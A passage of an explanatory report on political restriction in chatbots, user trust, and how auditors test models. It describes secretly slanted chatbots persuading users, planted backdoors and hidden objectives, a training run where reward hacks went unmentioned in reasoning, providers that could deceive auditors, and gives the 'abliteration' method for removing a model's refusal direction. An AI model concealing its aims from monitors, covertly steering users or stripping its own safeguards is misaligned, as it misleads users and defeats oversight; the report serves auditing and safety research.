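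These leads came mainly from people who trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI. The table gives estimates for people whose trust was one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Trust in the government's handling of AI | Kind of trust in the chatbot | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Low | Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | Cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 |
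| High | Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that people with high trust in the government interpret a Chinese chatbot's restrictions as a sign of safety. The survey cannot confirm this because it did not measure opinions about restrictions, and respondents with high trust may not have noticed any. The sample also leaned towards students, and most people in China do not bypass the barriers to ChatGPT.

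Some users do notice. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese chatbots, often because their data would stay in China or because they were proud of a Chinese product. But a lawyer said that when asked about the government's shortcomings, Chinese chatbots gave set phrases that never mentioned a real flaw, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her information from the American government, but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not see them.

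The lawyer recognised the restriction by asking two chatbots the same question. Most people use a chatbot to avoid that kind of work, and experiments show how they fare when they see only one chatbot's answer.

### Experiments with secretly slanted chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three were GPT-3.5, and hidden instructions produced the slant. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

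In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and revised their plan after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and added 5.5 to veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education. In another task, on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end than usual), the chatbot moved opinions in several groups, including some whose party leaned the opposite way from it.

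The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version about a more equitable society. Someone checking each sentence for errors might have found few.

Afterwards, 54% of participants who had used a slanted version said it was biased. Guessing would produce about the same result on a yes-or-no question, so this is weak evidence that people can recognise a slant. Those who called the chatbot biased moved towards its position about as much as those who did not, though Fisher and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected in a few comparisons, but something else about them could explain this.

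People's politics also affect whether they perceive bias. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, the odds that a user perceived bias rose by 32% with each step to the right on the political scale. A user's impression is therefore a poor measure of how slanted a chatbot is.

Slant may be even harder to notice when AI helps people write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. This shift was larger than when people only read the suggestions as ordinary text, partly because the assistant led people to put its views into their own writing.

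Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions in the prompt by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

### Do warnings and labels help?

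In the writing experiments, warning participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after the task, made no difference, as the senior author, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American.

A warning did help people resist persuasion in a different setting. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to change 2,144 Americans' minds about a mistaken economic belief they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

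Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28% of the effect:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 0.28

The 95% confidence interval is 16% to 40%. Participants who saw this warning wrote more and argued more. People who saw a general notice that AI models have biases that companies try to correct were significantly easier to persuade than those who saw the partisan warnings.

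The results may differ because DiGiuseppe and Robison told people which way the chatbot leaned and then had it argue with them openly. A person completing a suggested sentence has no one to argue with. Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning.

The warning also made people less accurate. The chatbot was defending the consensus among academic economists and had been told to remain truthful. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. A warning can make people doubt a chatbot without helping them tell its accurate answers from its slanted ones.

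Naming a chatbot's country of origin may have even less effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot presented as either the American DiscoveryAI or the Chinese ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's opinion on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Opinions moved an average of about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, from 25.4 to 35.8. There was no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so some of this movement could be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. But the movement was about the same under both labels.

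Before the debate, participants rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot as equally capable but somewhat less honest and well-meaning. This lower trust did not make them harder to persuade. Neither debate was about a subject such as Taiwan, on which Americans might expect a Chinese chatbot to follow an official line. The label could matter more on such subjects.

### Censorship that people notice

These experiments used models that researchers had slanted or instructed to persuade. Studies of internet censorship in China show how people react to real restrictions, and suggest that the reaction depends heavily on whether people feel they have lost something.

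In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), software that can bypass such blocks. Many of them had shown little interest in politics, but once they had a VPN, they also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier, and began reading censored political pages on Wikipedia.

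Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing a free tool for accessing the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect on how much sensitive news the students read. About half never used the tool, and the others spent hardly any time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students also received temporary encouragement, including paid quizzes about foreign news. They kept reading such news after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

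The Instagram users had lost something they used every day. The students probably knew that China censored the internet, but they had grown up without the blocked news and had little reason to miss it. Once they had read some, many wanted more, so their earlier lack of interest did not mean the information was worthless to them.

A chatbot's refusal is more like the Instagram block, because the user asked for something and did not get it. A fluent answer that gives the government's account is more like the news the students had never read. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, a refusal is more likely than a slanted answer to send them elsewhere. China's 5% limit on refusing must-answer questions would then be useful to censors as well as convenient for users. The comparison is limited because one refused question is a much smaller loss than a whole social network, and neither study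 involved chatbots.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person who acts on a chatbot's answers relies on it but may not trust it, perhaps using it only because it is free or because an employer provides it. Heersmink and colleagues define trust as an attitude of the user, who expects the system to be competent at a task. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which must be competent and must also signal which tasks people should not leave to it, so that they can adjust their trust.

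People who distrust American models but use ChatGPT are relying on it without trusting it. Participants who took a slanted chatbot for a neutral one may have trusted an untrustworthy system. Trustworthiness varies by subject. DeepSeek may deserve trust on algebra but very little on the Tiananmen killings. A chatbot that says it cannot discuss those killings is more trustworthy in one respect than one that presents the official account as settled fact, because its users know they need to look elsewhere.

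It can be reasonable to trust something you cannot inspect. Most patients take drugs without knowing how they work, and depositors trust banks whose loans they cannot examine. In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, Schneier explains this kind of trust as confidence in rules. Airline passengers do not know the pilot, but they trust a system that puts trained and rested pilots in the cockpit. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have legal duties to act in their clients' interests, and Schneier argues that governments should place similar duties on the companies that control AI.

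Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to a product whose customers do not know when they are using it, how it works or who profits from it. They argue that few people would accept a food or financial investment on those terms, and they recommend "hopeful skepticism" towards AI instead of trust.

Some institutional checks on chatbots now exist, but they differ from those on doctors and banks:

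| Check | Doctors and banks | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Regulators grant licences and can withdraw them | China requires a filing and a test that includes political criteria; the United States has no general licence |
| Duty to the user | Doctors must act in the patient's interest | Neither China's Interim Measures nor the American purchasing rules create such a duty |
| Inspection | Supervisors can examine records and practices | Chinese regulators can inspect companies but must keep what they learn confidential; outside auditors usually see much less |
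| Penalties | Patients can sue, and regulators can fine a bank | China penalises prohibited content; the FTC proposes to treat some hidden steering as deception |
| Judgement of other experts | Doctors can assess a colleague's work | Researchers publish tests, but a new version can make them out of date |

A check justifies trust only in what it covers. China has the most detailed political test of chatbots, but a chatbot passes partly by refusing questions that users may have good reason to ask, so government approval is evidence that its political answers are restricted. An office worker among the Shanghai interviewees preferred a Chinese chatbot because she could seek legal protection at home if it misused her data. That is a sensible reason to trust the chatbot with her data, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers about the government more trustworthy.

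Checks can also come from outside government. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) points out that people once had similar worries about Wikipedia, whose authors are mostly unknown to its readers. Its editors developed policies that made it harder to add misinformation, and readers can follow an article's citations. If a chatbot links to its sources, users can check those too, but they still cannot see which pages it passed over.

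People who cannot assess an expert's reasoning can still judge the expert by indirect evidence. Heersmink and colleagues list several kinds that the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified: the quality of the expert's arguments, agreement with other experts, those experts' opinion of the person, past accuracy, and signs of bias or self-interest. Fluent argument is poor evidence of a chatbot's expertise because, as Magnus notes, a model can write in an expert's style without the knowledge that usually goes with it. Self-interest is easier to judge because users can often find out which company runs a chatbot and which country's laws apply to it.

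People use chatbots every day, so the evidence they are most likely to have about whether to trust one is how accurate it has been in the past. That evidence can be badly misleading about political restrictions.

### What one refusal tells a user

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is restricted on some political subject. The user then asks it hundreds of questions about cooking, chemistry and grammar, and it answers them correctly. These answers are good evidence that the chatbot is reliable on those subjects, but if restricted and unrestricted chatbots answer such questions equally well, the user's estimate should still be 20%.

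Magnus describes a similar problem with ordinary errors. With a human source, people often check the parts of a subject they know and then trust the rest. This works because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where theirs did. But ChatGPT gave him good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and wrong ones about an obscure thesis related to it. Political restrictions make the problem worse, because a developer may have trained the model to behave differently on the subjects where the user most needs an independent source.

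A question on the sensitive subject is much more informative. Suppose restricted chatbots refuse 36% of such questions, the rate that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek in Chinese, and unrestricted ones refuse 2%. Out of 1,000 chatbots like the one in the example, 200 would be restricted and 800 would not:

| After one sensitive question | Restricted | Unrestricted | Chance that the chatbot is restricted |
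|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 72 | 16 | 72 ÷ 88 = 82% |
| It answers | 128 | 784 | 128 ÷ 912 = 14% |

One refusal raises the chance that a chatbot is restricted from 20% to about 82%, because unrestricted chatbots rarely refuse. One answer lowers it from 20% to only about 14%, because even restricted chatbots answer most of the time.

The same calculation works for other numbers. It starts with the odds that the chatbot is restricted, here 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplies them by a ratio:

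new odds = old odds × (how often restricted chatbots respond this way ÷ how often unrestricted ones do)

For a refusal, this gives 0.25 × (0.36 ÷ 0.02) = 4.5. Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a chance of 82%.

Users should therefore test a chatbot with more than one question on the subject they care about. If it answered five sensitive questions and each answer counted as independent evidence, the chance of a restriction would fall to about 3%. Real answers are less independent. A chatbot may discuss five historical events freely and still refuse to discuss a jailed dissident, and repeating one question five times adds little if a keyword filter treats it the same way each time.

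### Where the example is too simple

In the example, every answer counts as reassuring, but DeepSeek-R1 gave the official line more often than it refused to answer. A user who took the official line as a sign of openness would become more confident for the wrong reason. A better test is to look for specific facts that a government would want to leave out, such as the number of people killed or the name of an arrested critic, though the user must already know some of those facts or find them elsewhere.

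A refusal can also come from caution. GPT-5.2, for instance, refused 24% of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive countries. If unrestricted chatbots refused the user's questions that often, one refusal would raise the chance of a restriction only from 20% to 27%. Asking for the same thing about another country, as the researchers did, helps users distinguish caution from a restriction.

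The starting figure of 20% is arbitrary, and users can often choose a better one. For a question about Tiananmen put to an app that Chinese regulators have approved, 95% would be more reasonable, and one answer would then lower the chance only to about 93%. Knowing who runs the chatbot, and under which laws, can be more useful than asking it many test questions.

Chinese models also differ widely in how often they refuse. A company can change its model or filters between one conversation and the next, so a user may learn little about today's version from last spring's result.

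The most practical way to check a chatbot's answer to an important political question is to ask a second chatbot from a different company and country. Magnus doubts that consulting several chatbots is much better than consulting one. This objection is serious for errors the chatbots share, but weaker for political restrictions, which vary between countries and companies. If DeepSeek omits a protest that Claude describes, the user knows what to look up. Agreement is less informative when the models learned from the same state-scripted text, and the user then has to check court records, independent reporting or eyewitness accounts.

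## What can an outside auditor establish, and with what access?

Comparing two chatbots helps a user check one answer. An outside auditor, such as a university group or a nonprofit testing organisation, can ask thousands of questions and sometimes examine the model or the company's records. How much the auditor can conclude depends largely on what access the company allows.

Most audits rely on black-box access, which only lets an auditor send questions and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. White-box access, or permission to examine a model's weights and internal activity, lets an auditor attack the model more effectively, interpret it and retrain it. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and internal test results.

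*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access works on any model, exposes fewer trade secrets than deeper access would, and provides evidence about the system itself, which a company's documents may not. The two papers are compatible because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

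*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access beyond the minimum is highly limited and that developers decide who gets it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests white-box access for cases such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities. Studies of political restrictions in closed models would seldom qualify, so researchers will probably have to keep doing them from the outside.

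| Access | What it can settle about political restriction | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Whether this version refuses or slants the tested subjects, and whether it treats countries differently | The cause, untested triggers, and behaviour after an update |
| Control over settings and the system prompt | Whether the restriction persists under other instructions, and how much answers vary | What the public app's hidden prompt contains, and what its filters block |
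| Weights and internal activity | Whether the restriction is in the model, and often whether the model has learned the facts it withholds | Who wanted the restriction, and whether the public service runs these weights |
| Training data, documents and staff | What the developer taught the model, who approved it, and whether a government asked for it | Whether the records are complete, and whether a policy worked in practice |

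### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from those that users send, and the chatbot answers all of them properly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

When a test finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of questions. A chatbot that receives 100 million questions a day could stay within a limit of 0.1% and still fail 100,000 times a day.

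The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Users rarely ask about any one dissident or massacre, so a random sample may not include the subject. If one question in a million contains a particular trigger, a random sample of 3,000 questions has a 0.3% chance of including it. An auditor would need about three million questions for a 95% chance.

Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 3,000 requests at random would have had about a 41% chance of finding no affected requests (0.9997³⁰⁰⁰). Even if the sample had included one, the auditor would have seen only a weaker answer, with nothing to mark it as restricted.

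Auditors therefore choose sensitive subjects deliberately, but covering many of them leaves few questions for each. Splitting 3,000 questions evenly among the 96 topics in *R1dacted* would give about 31 per topic. If the chatbot answered all 31 questions on one topic, its failure rate on that topic could still be as high as 9%.

Auditors also have to guess what might trigger a failure. CrowdStrike linked weaker code to phrases that were irrelevant to the programming tasks, so a test of political questions would not have found the problem. Some Chinese input filters react to combinations of words, and 10,000 common words form about 50 million pairs.

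*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can use the mathematics of digital signatures to build a secret trigger into a model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody limited to black-box access could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Political censorship can't be hidden this well, because it has to work on questions that ordinary people ask, and an auditor who knows a country's politics can guess many of those. The proof is more relevant to an owner who wants a chatbot to change its behaviour only on a secret signal.

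### When more questions help more than more access

An auditor can be limited by too few questions or too little computing power, as well as by a lack of access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three in three simulated audits and measured how well the auditor did with each combination.

In one audit, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, so they knew the right answers. Asking more questions and using more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the models' internals did.

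Comparing refusal rates between countries is a similar task. The Oversight Board's estimate of the gap between restrictive and permissive places was imprecise, partly because the Board used so few different prompts. More prompts would probably have improved the estimate more than a copy of the model's weights. The Board would have needed deeper access to find the cause of the gap.

The second audit by Goyal and colleagues tested for manipulation by a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in detecting this. The experiment used 1,500 small models that sort inputs into categories, not chatbots, but a chatbot company could deceive auditors in a similar way. It could recognise their accounts and send their questions to a less restricted version of the chatbot. Auditors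 can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and mixing their questions with everyday ones.

### What control over the settings adds

A programming interface may let an auditor write the system prompt, adjust the randomness of the answers and see the probability the model gives each possible next word. Researchers often call such partial access "grey-box". It permits experiments that an app doesn't. In one, making DeepSeek-R1 reason before it answered removed most of its censorship.

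Auditors can also ask far fewer questions if they can see word probabilities. If a model begins its answer with "yes" only 2% of the time, the probabilities show this immediately, while an auditor who sees only the answers needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one "yes".

However, an interface may not behave like the app. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the product people use. For example, an audit of the downloaded QwQ-32B would have falsely reassured users of its web chat, which was stricter.

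Companies can also change a chatbot's political answers within days, as xAI did with Grok, and need not tell anyone. An audit report describes the version the auditors tested, so it may be out of date before publication.

An auditor can check for changes after an update with little effort by repeating part of the test. If the update makes a chatbot refuse 5% of the questions it used to answer, an auditor who repeats 60 randomly chosen questions that it previously answered has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one new refusal (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). One refusal could be chance, so the auditor should repeat that question several times and test others like it. This method detects new refusals much more easily than a gradual change of emphasis.

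### Is the provider serving the model it names?

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest host could save money by answering with a weaker model. Such a host could also serve a politically altered version under the original's name.

Asking the chatbot which model it is proves little, and a single answer may not help either, because the same model can answer differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers statistically. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then scores how similar each pair of answers is. Roughly speaking, the test calculates:

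difference = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the auditor pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the difference for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the provider is probably serving something else.

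With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In tests of commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had released. The likely reasons include compressing the model to save money and different software settings, so this isn't evidence of political tampering. The audit comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Amazon's copy found a difference but likewise could not identify its cause.

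The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-6.2 or Gemini. They can only compare today's answers with those they saved earlier, which may reveal a change in the answers but not what the company changed. This comparison, too, can miss changes that the prompts do not cover. For example, questions about cooking would not detect a change limited to answers about Taiwan.

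### Searching for a hidden aim

Researchers can measure how much access helps an auditor by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, to get high scores from them.

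The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, including that reward models supposedly prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that this training had not covered, which suggests it had learned the general aim as well as particular habits.

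Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the aim, while the team that could only ask it questions did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the training documents and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns people can try to name.

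Only one team worked without the weights and data, so it might have failed partly because of who was on it. The training documents also described the flaws in plain words that a search could find. A company's written instructions to its raters might reveal a political restriction just as clearly, but no single document would reveal a bias inherited from millions of news pages.

A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), shows that questions can sometimes uncover a secret if the auditor controls how the answer begins. Researchers trained three groups of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. The secret was a keyword in the first group, the user's gender in the second, and an instruction hidden in a simple code in the third. The third group resembles a chatbot that follows a hidden system prompt. One of the most effective methods was to write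 the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. Some programming interfaces allow this, but chatbot apps generally don't.

In their third audit, Goyal and colleagues used small detectors to check whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to the first internal layer produced most of the improvement in detection, and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the detectors' training. In a political audit, a detector trained on ordinary lies, such as false quiz answers, may miss an official account that leaves out the main fact.

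### Drawing facts out of censored models

Planted secrets are artificial because researchers choose them and train the model to keep them. Chinese open-weight models offer a more realistic test because their developers trained them to withhold real facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* applies a wide range of elicitation techniques to these models.

Some methods require only control over the text the model receives. The auditor can write the opening of the model's answer, show it examples of candid answers, or give it an unfinished passage to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The last method may avoid some of the restrictions because developers mostly use chats to train models to refuse.

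Other techniques need the weights. The auditor can train the model further on examples of honesty, or remove the internal pattern associated with refusal, which people call "abliteration". To find this pattern, the auditor averages the model's internal activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers, and subtracts one average from the other. Both averages are long lists of numbers, and their difference gives a direction, r. After scaling r to length 1, the auditor removes that direction from the activity x while the model is writing:

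new x = x − (x · r) r

The term x · r measures how strongly the current activity points towards refusal. Subtracting the part that points towards refusal leaves the rest unchanged, so the model can often still write normally but is much less likely to refuse.

If a model then describes a protest accurately, it had already learned the facts when it refused to answer. The technique is less useful against DeepSeek-R1's usual form of censorship, which is to give the official line instead of refusing. It can also make a model answer questions about facts it never learned, so the auditor needs a reliable source to tell recovered facts from invented ones. Perplexity's retrained model, for example, gave a false account of Qin Yongmin.

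*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* also tests ways to detect false answers without such a source. One method is to ask the model whether its answer was true. Another is to use a probe, a small program trained to recognise deception from the model's internal activity.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that even models that answer factually can detect political content. To establish censorship, an auditor therefore has to show not only that a model recognises the subject of Tiananmen, but also that changing the internal activity behind that recognition changes the answer. Even that would not identify who wanted the restriction, since training on a government's instructions and training on an owner's preferences could leave similar patterns in the weights.

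### Can written reasoning serve as evidence?

Reading a model's reasoning is much easier than interpreting its internal activity, and it has exposed problems such as the hidden instruction in Grok's prompt. But the reasoning can omit what influenced the model, and training can make such omissions more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the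 run to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The run was small, did not produce a public model, and concerned shortcuts rather than politics. But a developer who penalised a model for mentioning censorship rules might get a similar result.

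Nearly two-thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end of the run. A political instruction mentioned in the reasoning is therefore a valuable lead, which the auditor can check by removing the instruction and asking the question again. If the reasoning mentions no instruction, that is weak evidence that no restriction exists. An auditor should also ask whether the developer ever trained the model on the contents of its reasoning, because outsiders usually can't tell from the model's answers.

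Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum comments, Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Company records and withheld evidence

Documents and staff are the best sources on who decided what. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. For a chatbot's system prompt, these could include, respectively, who has authority over it, the rule for approving changes, the log of actual changes, and tests of their effects. The paper warns that an auditor with restricted access can judge only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works.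 For example, an auditor who read only xAI's policy for reviewing changes to Grok's prompt would have missed that someone bypassed the review process in May 2025.

The best recent evidence of how private records can change an assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its work does not concern political answers. In a pilot METR ran in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of private information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

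In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that its models might pursue aims the company did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

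Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they saw more than the public did but still depended on what Anthropic chose to write down.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

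Even with deeper access, METR could not fully show the public its reasons. In a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones. Without that right, readers might not know that anything was missing.

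The outside inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had tighter limits. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. An audit of political restriction under those terms might never examine whether a government had made a request, unless the company agreed to include that question.

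Auditors with access to staff and records still need to test the system from outside. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single group sees everything. Company staff know the most about the system, but outside researchers and users may encounter behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

### Proving which model answered

Even if an auditor examines a model thoroughly and finds no political restrictions, users still need to know that the public chatbot runs that model. Cryptographic proofs could establish this without the company having to publish the weights.

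Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first makes a commitment, which works like a tamper-proof fingerprint of the model's weights. For each response, the provider can produce a proof that the committed model generated that response. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it doesn't reveal the weights to the person checking it. If the provider secretly switched models, it could not produce a valid proof for the new model's responses under the old commitment.

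The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a response takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it. Requiring proof of only one response in 1,000 would add about 7–10% to the provider's computing. Checking 300 responses at random would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong model 1% of the time. The provider must not know in advance which responses it will have to prove, or it could use the right model only for those.

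Other designs make different compromises:

| Method | What it checks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | A response came from committed weights, which stay secret | 70–95 times the computing |
| *Sable* | A response came from known weights | Unsuitable for closed models |
| TOPLOC | The provider did not alter the model | The checker must have the weights |
| Secure hardware | A chip loaded particular software and weights | Users must trust the chip and its maker |

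*Sable* (2026) suits audits of open-weight models. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a compact summary of the model's internal activity, and the checker compares it with the activity of a trusted copy. This takes much less computation than a full cryptographic proof, but like the statistical test, it does not help users of closed models.

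*FlashProve* and *Sable* both prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services normally use a different kind of arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove responses from models as companies run them. The proofs would also cover the hidden system prompt, without revealing it, and the amount of reasoning the provider paid for. Song has checked the central mathematics by computer, but no major chatbot offers such proofs to its users.

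Secure hardware is closer to everyday use. In a process called attestation, a chip measures the software loaded onto it and signs the result with a secret key. This adds far less computing than a cryptographic proof. But in October 2025, university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that could extract such keys and forge the results using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The chatbot company or its hosting provider usually has that access.

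None of these methods shows that the model is impartial. DeepSeek could prove that every answer came from the published R1 weights, and R1 would still call Taiwan part of China. A proof covering a secret system prompt might show that the company used the same prompt for everyone, but users would not know whether the prompt favoured a politician. An external filter could also remove an answer after the model produced it, and the proof would not reveal this unless it covered the filter too.

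Proofs would be most useful combined with an audit. If the auditor published the fingerprint of the model it had tested, users could check that later answers came from the same weights and detect an unannounced change. The company would then need a new audit before it could make the same claim about the new model.

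## What do companies and governments disclose?

Outside testers can often show that a chatbot withholds something, but the reason is usually in the records of the company or of a government that made a demand. Companies publish a fair amount about how they want their chatbots to behave, much less about training data, and almost nothing about what governments have asked them to change.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

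*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its release and use. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has published enough information.

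The researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports on their own practices. The team used public sources to compile reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then dispute its scores or clarify its disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A low score may therefore partly reflect how little a company engaged with the researchers.

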